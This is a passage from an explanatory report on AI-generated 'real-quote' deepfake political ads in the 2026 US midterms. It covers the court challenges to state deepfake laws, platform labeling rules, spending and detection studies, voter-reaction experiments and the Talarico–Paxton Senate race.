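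A 2024 Minnesota bill proposed adding a test of whether viewers would get a "fundamentally and materially different understanding" than they would from the original version, according to the Minnesota Legislature. The current law doesn't include this test.

### Why courts have blocked some of these laws

The First Amendment strongly protects political speech, even when it is misleading. A law that restricts speech because of its content usually has to survive *strict scrutiny*, meaning the state must have a compelling reason for the law and restrict no more speech than necessary. Judges generally accept that protecting elections is a compelling reason, but states have had more trouble meeting the second requirement.

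The main California case began with a parody video in which Chris Kohls used a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, then the Democratic presidential candidate. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2839 on September 17, 2024, and Kohls sued the same day. He argued that the law let candidates, election officials and everyone who saw his videos sue him from 120 days before an election until 60 days after it, according to the court's first order in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked the law two weeks later.

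On August 29, 2025, Mendez struck down the law. According to a published summary of the opinion in *Kohls v. Bonta*, the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that Mendez also found that the law censored and compelled speech, and that California had less restrictive ways to protect elections. The law compelled speech by requiring satirists to add a label, which Kohls complained would have filled his screen at the required size.

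Mendez also found the law too vague, partly because California could not say whether Kohls's own video violated it, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*. The institute represents Kohls, so its account is partisan. Still, if the state's lawyers couldn't classify a parody with an obviously invented script, a campaign could hardly be sure how they would classify a video that adds an AI-generated facial expression to a real quote.

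Earlier that month, Mendez had struck down AB 2655, which would have made large social media platforms remove election deepfakes that users reported. Elon Musk's X Corp. was among the challengers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez ruled that the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal provision that shields online services from most liability for their users' posts. California appealed on September 19, 2025, and the challengers filed their brief defending the AB 2655 ruling on March 11, 2026, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute reports.

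The California rulings don't rule out every labeling requirement. A separate state law requires candidates and political action committees to disclose when they use AI to create or substantially alter an ad. That law remained in place when Mendez first blocked AB 2839, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). Such a requirement suits real-quote deepfakes because it depends on the use of AI, whether or not the quote is authentic.

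In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's ban on "materially deceptive media" in a case brought by the satirical website The Babylon Bee. The ban covered media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects (The Washington Times, 2026), a risk that most effective attack ads carry, including fair ones.

#### Montana

In Montana's case, a political committee called Accountability in State Government used AI to alter pictures of candidates for its mailers. The mailers showed candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins, and another candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), the flags and pins symbolized legislation the candidates had supported. The institute represents the committee in this case too, and its argument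 resembles the NRSC's claim that it only visualized Schumer's words, since both ads' makers invented a scene to illustrate a position the politician really took.

Three candidates filed complaints, and Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, opened an investigation. The day before a court hearing in August 2026, he filed a declaration that the mailers were satire and that he would dismiss the complaints, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026).

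Judge Susan Watters ruled on September 16 that the committee still had reason to fear enforcement. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that her order allowed the committee to run the ads it planned for the general election. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* says she found that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrow enough. But her order protects only the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, so Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else.

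#### Minnesota

Minnesota's stricter ban has lasted longer, mainly for procedural reasons. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, challenged it in September 2024. On February 9, 2026, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, refused to block the ban while the case continued. Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction, which undercut her claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The refusal doesn't show that the ban is constitutional.

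X Corp. sued separately. In July 2025, the court paused its constitutional claims until the appeal by Kohls and Franson ended but let its Section 230 claim proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). Judge Laura Provinzino rejected that claim in December because X had not shown that it was likely to break the law. The ban requires intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, and X's lawyer admitted that the company's filings did not show it ever spread deepfakes with that intent, as MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported. X then amended its challenge. In September 2026, the state's attorney general asked the judge to dismiss the new version, again arguing that X faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge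 Deepfake Law*.

| State law | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| California AB 2839, on deceptive election content | Struck down on August 29, 2025 |
| California AB 2655, on removal by platforms | Struck down in August 2025; on appeal in March 2026 |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Struck down in January 2026 |
| Minnesota's deepfake ban | Enforceable; the state asked a judge in September 2026 to dismiss X's amended challenge |
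| Montana SB 25 | Enforceable, except against the committee and treasurer who sued |

Most of the successful challengers made satire, and the NRSC's two ads are not obviously satire. A narrower law might exempt parody and still cover a realistic fake of Schumer. But when the quote is accurate, the law's defenders would have to show that the false performance does enough harm by itself to justify the law.

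Texas's deepfake provision faces a related risk. In 2023, a state appeals court struck down a provision that made it a crime to misrepresent the true source of a campaign communication, according to the National Law Review. Both provisions are in the same section of the Election Code, but the ruling did not concern the deepfake provision.

### When is an accurate quotation false?

In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court considered how far a writer may change a quotation before it becomes legally false. The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had sued over a profile by the journalist Janet Malcolm, which quoted him as saying that colleagues thought of him as an "intellectual gigolo". He denied saying this, and the phrase was not in the tape recordings of their interviews.

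As a public figure, Masson had to prove that Malcolm had published something defamatory that she knew was false, or had recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Court rejected his argument that deliberately changing someone's words was enough. Writers tidy up speech all the time, and a deliberate alteration amounts to a knowing falsehood only if it results in "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". For example, Masson had said on tape that he "just liked" a name, and Malcolm quoted him as saying that "it sounded better". The Court considered that difference immaterial. It sent most of the other disputed passages back for further proceedings.

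For a real-quote deepfake, this test would focus on the delivery. The NRSC did not change a word of Schumer's sentence, but if the printed answer was meant to reassure Democrats and the grinning version comes across as gloating, the meaning has arguably changed. The Court also made two observations that fit the synthetic Schumer well. A false quotation can hurt someone because "the manner of expression" suggests a bad trait or an attitude that the person doesn't hold, and people readily believe a quotation in which someone condemns himself.

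The test also applies to wording the ads changed. "So true, so true" adds an endorsement that Talarico never gave. Paxton's change from six "sexes" to six "genders" is closer to Malcolm's kind of alteration, and a court would have to decide whether ordinary viewers would think the two claims mean the same thing. Viewers would notice the difference between crediting modern science and crediting God, but they might take that part as a joke.

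The comparison with *Masson* fails because a court could check Malcolm's quotations against tapes, whereas Talarico's posts have no spoken original and nobody has published a recording of Schumer's interview. Schumer could testify that he wasn't gloating, but he would have to prove that the implied tone was false, using little more than his own account and the rest of the printed answer.

Readers also take quotation marks to mean that the words are the speaker's own. Viewers have no equally settled convention for an AI-generated face in an attack ad. The Court accepted that readers may understand quotations differently in a work identified as a docudrama or a reconstruction from memory. The NRSC could compare its "dramatic reading" to such a work, and a critic could reply that a notice in faint type does little to inform viewers.

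*Masson* also doesn't cover a neutral fake. Suppose the NRSC had made Schumer recite his full answer in a flat voice with a serious face. Viewers would have learned accurately what he told Punchbowl, so the meaning would not have changed materially, but they would still have been watching a recording of something that never happened on camera. Defamation law protects people's reputations and was not designed to protect the value of recordings as evidence. An election law might try to protect that value, but it would need to define a deepfake by whether the recording is real rather than whether the words are.

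### The federal position

There is no general federal rule on AI in political ads. Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in 2023 for a rule on deceptive deepfakes. The commission declined in September 2024 and instead issued an interpretation that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

That ban only prohibits federal candidates and their agents from fraudulently presenting themselves as speaking or acting for an opponent on a matter that damages the opponent. Forging a letter from a rival's campaign would be a clear example. A complainant could argue that using a synthetic Talarico amounts to pretending to speak for the real one, but neither sponsor hid its role. The NRSC put its own logo on its Talarico ad, and Paxton appeared in his to say that he had approved the message. The NRSC is also a party committee,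 so a complainant would have to show that it had acted as a candidate's agent. The commission had too few members to open an investigation when the NRSC posted the Schumer video.

State laws might fill the gap, but they may not apply to federal races. The Federal Election Campaign Act overrides state law "with respect to election to Federal office". Courts have often read that phrase narrowly, but it's unclear whether they would let states police deepfakes of US Senate candidates. The states have not reached a consensus either, so Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, advises campaigns to prepare for "outdated rules written for other problems".

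Representative Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, made the proposal that best fits real-quote deepfakes. According to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, her October 2026 plan would require simulated or altered video or audio of candidates to carry either the words "AI Disclaimer" or a symbol with the letters "AI", similar to the copyright symbol. A video of a synthetic Talarico is simulated whether he reads real posts or sings an invented song, so the sponsor would have to label both. The Schumer video might not need a label because he wasn't a candidate. A small symbol also wouldn't show viewers whether the quote was real.

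The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which Senators Amy Klobuchar and Josh Hawley introduced in 2023 and Klobuchar reintroduced in 2025, would ban some deepfakes outright. It would cover AI-generated media that leads a reasonable person to believe the person depicted engaged in speech or "expressive conduct" that never happened. A grin could count as expressive conduct, so the bill could cover a real quote with an invented delivery better than most state laws do. But it would probably face the same constitutional objections as the bans in California and Hawaii.

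The Talarico ad prompted Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, to call for national protections, according to Dale. Axios reported in June 2026 that Democrats wanted to make disclosure mandatory if they retook Congress.

### Meta, Google and X

Platforms can require labels without meeting the constitutional tests that apply to governments. Their rules also tend to cover real quotes more clearly than state laws do, because they apply when any one of several conditions is met.

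Meta has required labels on certain political ads on Facebook and Instagram since January 2024. Advertisers must disclose realistic AI-generated or digitally altered material that shows a real person "saying or doing something they did not say or do". It is unclear whether that wording alone covers the NRSC's video of Schumer, because he did say the quoted words. But the rule also covers a realistic depiction of an event that allegedly occurred if it is "not a true image, video, or audio recording of the event". Schumer's remark to Punchbowl was a real event, and the video is not a true recording of it. No other major rule comes as close to describing a real-quote deepfake. The rule applies to paid political ads, not to everything a committee posts on its own account.

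Google requires election advertisers to disclose synthetic material that inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events. YouTube, which Google owns, separately requires uploaders to disclose realistic material that makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event, or shows a realistic scene that never occurred. The video of a synthetic Schumer in the Senate halls would meet the last condition even if "say" in the first referred only to the words, which were real. The YouTube copy carried the "Altered or synthetic content" notice, so at least one fake video of a real quote has been labeled in practice.

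X, where the NRSC also posted the Schumer video, prohibits synthetic or manipulated media that may deceive people and lead to harm. If the quote is accurate, the sponsor can argue that the video doesn't deceive viewers or cause serious enough harm to break the rule. X left the Schumer video up for at least several weeks.

| Service | What the rule covers | Does it reach a verbatim reading? |
|---|---|---|
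| Meta, paid political ads | False speech or conduct, or an alleged event without a true recording | Yes, most clearly when the politician spoke the words somewhere |
| Google, election ads | Inauthentic depictions of people or events | Probably |
| YouTube, uploads | False speech or conduct, altered footage, or a realistic scene that never occurred | Yes, because of the scene |
| X, posts | Synthetic media that may deceive and cause harm | Unclear |

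Meta's rule applies slightly differently to Talarico's posts because he wrote them, so there was no speech to record. But the video shows him reading them aloud, which he did not do. The added remarks fall under the basic test on Meta, Google and YouTube whether or not writing counts as "saying".

Reuters reported that Meta and X label some AI-generated content but rely on notes from users instead of professional fact-checkers. A user writing a useful note on a real-quote deepfake would have to explain that only the performance is invented, which takes more thought than marking a made-up quote as false.

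### Complaints and enforcement

No complaint, prosecution or penalty over the Schumer, Talarico or Paxton ads has come to light. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* notes that there is no precedent on which uses of AI state deepfake laws cover, because of a lack of litigation under them. The cases in California, Minnesota and Montana have mostly concerned whether the laws are valid. The Montana complaints about doctored pictures are the closest example to enforcement against a comparable ad.

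The dates explain some of this. The NRSC posted its Talarico ad on March 11, 2026, eight days after the Texas primary and more than ten weeks before the May runoff, so it fell outside the state's 30-day period before either election. For the general election on November 3, that period began on October 4, and Paxton's ad was out by September 8, nearly four weeks earlier.

The Texas law could still apply to Paxton's ad. The 30-day limit concerns when a campaign puts the video in front of the public, not when it made the video, so a campaign that paid to keep showing an old ad in October could still commit the offense. There is no public evidence that Paxton's campaign did this, or that either NRSC ad ran again in those weeks. A prosecutor would also have had to persuade a jury that the campaign meant to deceive voters, which might have been difficult because the ad opens with a fanciful scene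 of God creating six genders.

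## How widely are such ads used, and do they help the campaigns that run them?

US campaigns and political groups spent about $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, most of it on the Republican side. Nobody seems to have counted how many of those ads were real-quote deepfakes, or shown whether such ads gain or lose votes for their sponsors. Many voters say they would hold AI use against a campaign, but participants in the largest experiment on the question didn't think less of the party responsible. James Talarico, the target of two of the best-known examples, won his Senate race in Texas, though that doesn't show the ads failed.

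### Counting AI ads

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University, counted AI-made and AI-enhanced ads three times before the election. It published the May count in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and the September count in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood (2026) reported the October figures in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

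| Date of count | Ads | Spending | Republican or conservative sponsors | Democratic or liberal sponsors | Ads with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| October 15 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The party columns show shares of ads. The remaining ads came from independent candidates and from groups advertising on issues. Republican ads made up 88% of spending in October, or around $120 million, according to Shuham.

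After the election, Deck (2026) reported a higher total in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, crediting it to Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute. Deck also writes that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. That is a surprisingly big jump from 81%, since it would take about 200 more ads, all of them Republican. The 90% may instead describe the Republican share of spending, which was already close to that figure.

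Greenwood reports that the Wesleyan group found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads for the 2024 elections. The increase since then is enormous even if that figure is too low. In May 2026, the group described its tracking of AI ads as new, so it may not have searched the older ads as thoroughly.

The researchers found ads by following news reports about AI ads, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and having their own staff flag ads that looked synthetic, which the team then checked. The spending figures are estimates from AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, and cover broadcast television, streaming television and online ads.

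The Wesleyan Media Project acknowledges that this is an undercount. No federal rule makes sponsors label AI, and a generated street scene or a touched-up background is easy to miss. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said the team could catch "obvious deepfakes", such as an ad in the Maine governor's race in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. If Democrats tend to use AI less conspicuously, the count also somewhat overstates the gap between the parties.

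The 88% figure is unlikely to exaggerate the difference between the parties by much. Republicans were outspending Democrats on Senate ads generally, by $267 million to $196 million from September 28 to October 11 (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), but their share of the two parties' combined spending was only 58%.

The share of ads with labels fell from 48% in May to 27% in September, but some of the fall probably reflects a better search for unlabeled ads. In May, the staff had only just started looking for them, so the first count relied more heavily on labeled ads. The number of labeled ads rose from about 16 to about 59, but the number without labels rose much faster. In September, unlabeled ads made up 69% of the ads and 78% of the spending, so sponsors spent more on the average unlabeled ad than on the average labeled one. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on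 almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, connect the missing labels to the patchwork of state laws.

None of these totals measures how common real-quote deepfakes are. They count an ad in which Talarico recites his own posts alongside one in which a synthetic Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Senate candidate, turns up uninvited at a birthday party and eats the leftover cake. Even the NRSC's ads vary. By the time Axios published *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, the committee had made more than half a dozen AI ads against Democrats, including a video-game-style ad about their Senate candidates in Michigan. Counting real-quote deepfakes separately would require tracing every synthetic politician's lines to a source, which fact-checkers have done for only a few ads.

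The spending totals also leave out free distribution. A committee that posts a video on X and lets journalists and supporters share it may spend nothing on airtime, so the Schumer video could have reached its 1.8 million viewers there without adding to the totals.

### AI in candidates' text and pictures

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, a University of Washington study, covers more routine material. Researchers collected text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office between 2023 and 2025. Detection software flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1% of about 105,000 images. The study didn't include video, so it can't show how many candidates made deepfakes of opponents speaking.

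The 6.1% figure for images is uncertain. The researchers tested their image detector on 340 pictures that an earlier study had sorted into equal groups of AI-made and other images. It wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 others, or roughly one in ten. That error rate alone could produce the whole 6.1%, so the rate must have been lower on campaign pictures, but nobody knows how much lower. The detector also missed about a third of the AI-made images. The upward trend from 2024 to 2025 is more informative than the level, since the same software judged both years.

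Candidates almost never disclosed their use of AI. The researchers found one notice on a campaign website, but it did not say what the AI had made. They found no disclosure in 505 X posts with flagged images. Most of these candidates may not have broken any rule, because most state laws cover only deceptive material and some of the flags were presumably wrong.

Republicans used AI only about 5% more than Democrats after the researchers adjusted for the office, the candidate's funding and other factors. The Republican lead in AI ads therefore seems to come more from a choice about advertising, and perhaps about attack ads in particular, than from a greater general willingness to use the technology. Incumbents used AI about 20% less than challengers.

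Campaign finance reports would not show how widely such ads are used either. Of 129 candidates who reported paying for AI tools, only four had paid for one that could make images or graphics. A consultant who produces a deepfake can presumably bill for it as ordinary production work.

The researchers also checked whether state laws affected AI use by comparing candidates in a state before and after its law took effect with candidates elsewhere in the same years. They found no detectable difference overall. Candidates for federal office used modestly less AI when a state law was in force, but the researchers caution that this doesn't show that the laws caused the difference. The comparison is also weak evidence about deepfakes, because it counts every flagged sentence and picture, including uses that a law against deceptive videos wouldn't discourage, such as writing a biography page with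 AI.

### Why campaigns make them

Republicans told Axios that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials. Campaigns also face fixed deadlines, as Greenwood points out, and software can produce a video of a talking politician in days. This saves money only on production, since television stations charge the same for airtime however the sponsor made the ad. By October, the ads in the Wesleyan count had cost an average of about $620,000 to air. Cheap production therefore matters most to small campaigns, and to committees that want to post a new video every time an opponent says something quotable.

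The greater attraction of a real-quote deepfake is that it needs no footage of the remark. It can also get a quote into the news twice. The NRSC animated a remark Schumer had made to Punchbowl News, and NPR, the Associated Press and others then repeated it to much larger audiences when they reported on the fake. An ordinary attack ad showing the quote as text would hardly have drawn the same coverage. And because the words were real, the NRSC could answer any complaint about the technology by pointing back to what Schumer had said.

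In November 2025, Representative Mike Collins's Senate campaign in Georgia released a deepfake in which Senator Jon Ossoff says that a shutdown would supposedly hurt farmers but that he has "only seen a farm on Instagram". Ossoff never said this, and his campaign replied that "Georgians don't take well to people who lie to them". According to Axios, Collins defended the deepfake by saying his team was "doing it just like the White House", which posts AI-generated attacks on President Trump's critics.

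Some sponsors may care more about getting attention than about persuading undecided voters. Rahmanan (2026), in *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever*, suggests that getting people to watch and share an ad has become as important as changing their minds, and uses Paxton's rewritten Genesis as an example. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* makes a similar argument about Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles whose cartoonish AI videos spread among online influencers who already liked him. Such attention can bring in donations and followers from across the country without producing many votes in Los Angeles. The blog's author admits to speculating, but the theory would explain why campaigns keep making ads whose effect on voters is uncertain.

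### What could go wrong for the sponsor

Sarah Kreps of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute thought Paxton had taken a pointless risk with his "King James" ad. She told Axios that the left and right both distrust AI, and that he would "probably be better served just letting the quotes speak for themselves" than inviting voters to associate him with it. Paxton could have followed her advice by playing real recordings, but the NRSC had no recordings of the quotes in its ads.

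The press coverage that makes a deepfake attractive to a sponsor can also work against the ad, because the sponsor can't control which part of the story readers remember. Reporters who write about the fake tend to look up the quote. In Talarico's case, they found its connection to the Atlanta shootings and the six remarks that the NRSC had made up.

Political operatives told Axios that voters might dismiss the ads as more of the "AI slop" that fills their social media feeds, or conclude that whoever made them is dishonest. Valentina Perez of GMMB, a Democratic ad firm, told Shuham that the firm asks clients to consider whether obvious AI would undercut an ad's message.

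### Do voters punish the sponsor?

In the 2024 experiment at New York University, an AI disclaimer made viewers think less of the fictional candidate whom the ad promoted. The wording of the disclaimers makes this look less like a reaction to AI itself. The researchers used the wordings that Michigan and Florida required, and only Florida's mentioned artificial intelligence. Scott Babwah Brennen told Marketplace that people who saw Michigan's label, which contains the word "manipulated", mostly guessed that the makers had used something like video editing. The experiment also used 2024 technology and unknown candidates.

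A sponsor faces this penalty only if viewers see a label. Nearly three-quarters of the AI ads in the October count had no label, and the NRSC's labels were easy to overlook. So candidates who properly disclose their use of AI may lose the most.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) directly tested whether a party loses support when it uses deception. They ran three studies with more than 7,600 Americans between April and June 2024, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

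In the first study, 1,199 people rated various uses of AI. Deepfakes in negative campaigning worried 72% of those who rated them, and 68% thought they violated campaign norms. Harmless deepfakes worried 56%, and using AI to decide where a campaign should spend its resources worried 50%.

The third study recruited 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. Some read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, some about deceptive uses by Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing. Supporters of both parties thought their own side's deceptive uses violated norms, but they rated their party no lower than people who had read nothing did. Independents didn't lower their ratings either. The researchers also ran tests designed to rule out a substantial change, which makes the result stronger than simply failing to find one.

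People reacted against AI instead. In the second study, 38% of those who had read about campaign deception supported halting the development and use of AI, compared with 29% of those who had not.

These results fit the NRSC's situation fairly well, because a party committee isn't on any ballot and has no approval rating of its own to lose. They fit Paxton's less well, because Jungherr and colleagues asked about parties, and a voter could think worse of Paxton without changing her mind about Republicans. People have also usually had opinions about parties for years, whereas the viewers in New York University's study knew nothing about the fictional candidates except what was in the ad. This difference might explain why the NYU researchers did find a penalty. A little-known candidate for local office probably has more to fear from a backlash than a national committee.

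Participants in the party experiments also read short descriptions rather than watching ads. The descriptions were about deception, and some people would not consider a labeled deepfake with a real quote deceptive. They would presumably disapprove less of such an ad, which makes a drop in party support even less likely.

Polls suggest a more serious backlash. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports that 44.7% of 1,000 adults surveyed in May 2026 said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI to write materials such as websites, ads and canvassing scripts. Another 44.3% said it would make no difference, and 11% said they would be more likely to support the candidate. Few campaigns could risk using AI to write a canvassing script if nearly half of voters really abandoned candidates for it, yet most political consultants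 now use AI every week. Respondents to such a question are predicting their own behavior without a party label or an opponent to weigh against the AI use, and some would never have voted for the candidate anyway.

The records of campaigns that used AI don't show whether such ads help. In July, Jackson (2026) reported for NPR that candidates who embraced AI content had mixed results. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* reports that three Republican-endorsed men lost a school board race near Columbus, Ohio, after publishing AI clips of their three Democratic-backed opponents, all women, saying outrageous things. But after Paxton's campaign showed a synthetic John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, Paxton beat Cornyn in the Republican runoff in May.

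### How Talarico and other Democrats responded

By October, Talarico had made AI use an issue in his own advertising. In one ad, he walks through a dim warehouse full of televisions playing Republican attacks on him. "No, I'm not a member of the Chinese Communist Party," he says, and he denies supporting sex change surgery for children. He then says he doesn't need AI, "because the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Shuham reports that another ad accuses Paxton of selling off Texas to build data centers and carries the notice "Made by humans, not AI".

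In the denials that Shuham quotes, Talarico rejects claims he could truthfully reject. He did not deny saying that God is nonbinary or that he was a Christian who hated Christianity, because he had said both. By objecting to AI ads as a group, he could cast doubt on the real quotes as well as the invented ones without repeating or defending what he had actually said. This was shrewd but not entirely fair to the ads that quoted him accurately, and it did little to help voters tell the two kinds apart.

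The data center ad also reversed the usual label, with a notice that no AI was used. A campaign that discloses AI risks losing viewers' trust, so a campaign that hasn't used any has a reason to say so. Nobody has published a test of whether the notice helped Talarico.

Other Democrats mostly stayed away from AI in ads. Kelly Dietrich, founder of the National Democratic Training Committee, told Shuham that more than 1,000 people have participated in the committee's course, which advises candidates against fake videos of opponents. Several Democratic strategists thought that voters' concerns about living costs, corporate power and authenticity outweighed any advantage Republicans might get from synthetic video.

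Besides objecting on principle, Democratic operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs, according to Axios. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but let them use Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. That policy covers office software and does not bind the party's candidates. Democratic sponsors paid for 12% of the AI ads in the October count. About 200 campaigns used CampSight, a tool from the advocacy arm of the progressive group Run for Something that monitors what chatbots tell voters about candidates.

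In New York, state Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI ad from the Republican campaign for governor because it allegedly lacked the label the state requires on materially deceptive media. The Republican side called the ad satire, Axios reports.

### The Texas result

Talarico defeated Paxton on November 3, 2026. No Democrat had won a Senate seat in Texas since Lloyd Bentsen in 1988, or any statewide election there since 1994, and Trump had carried the state by nearly 14 points in 2024 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). An election-night report gave Talarico 60% of the vote, but the count was not final.

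Paxton's loss to Talarico says little about whether deepfakes work, because there were plenty of other reasons for it. The Republican-controlled Texas House had impeached Paxton in 2023, but the state Senate acquitted him. Republican leaders had warned that nominating him could lose them the seat. Cobler does not mention AI ads. Radcliffe (2026), in *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough*, credits Talarico with winning over some moderate and college-educated Republicans who were uneasy about Paxton, and with making his Christian faith an advantage.

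Radcliffe's point about faith bears on the ads because the NRSC and Paxton had both tried to make Talarico's religion look ridiculous. The ads may have failed, or even helped him by drawing attention to his being a seminarian. But they may also have taken some churchgoing voters from him, in which case he would have won by more without the ads. His win is consistent with either explanation. Paxton's record is also inconclusive, since he used deepfakes in a primary he won and a general election he lost.

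The "King James" ad was also a very small part of the advertising Texans saw. Between September 8 and 27, just after its release, sponsors spent over $112 million on ads in the race, 82.5% of it from outside groups, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Paxton spent almost nothing apart from about $800,000 in coordination with the Republican Party. Even if all of that had gone to "King James", it would have been less than 1% of the total. Any large effect would have had to come through social media and news coverage, which reached people who were already following the race.

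No post-election study appears to have estimated the effect of the Texas ads, and a large effect was unlikely in the most expensive Senate race in the country. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that voters in major elections already get so many messages that one more makes little difference, whether a person or AI produced it. The institute considers strong direct effects on votes unlikely, but thinks AI content could matter more where voters have little other information. That is more true of school board and state House races than of Talarico against Paxton, and in those smaller races a synthetic clip may be the only time a voter sees the candidate speak.
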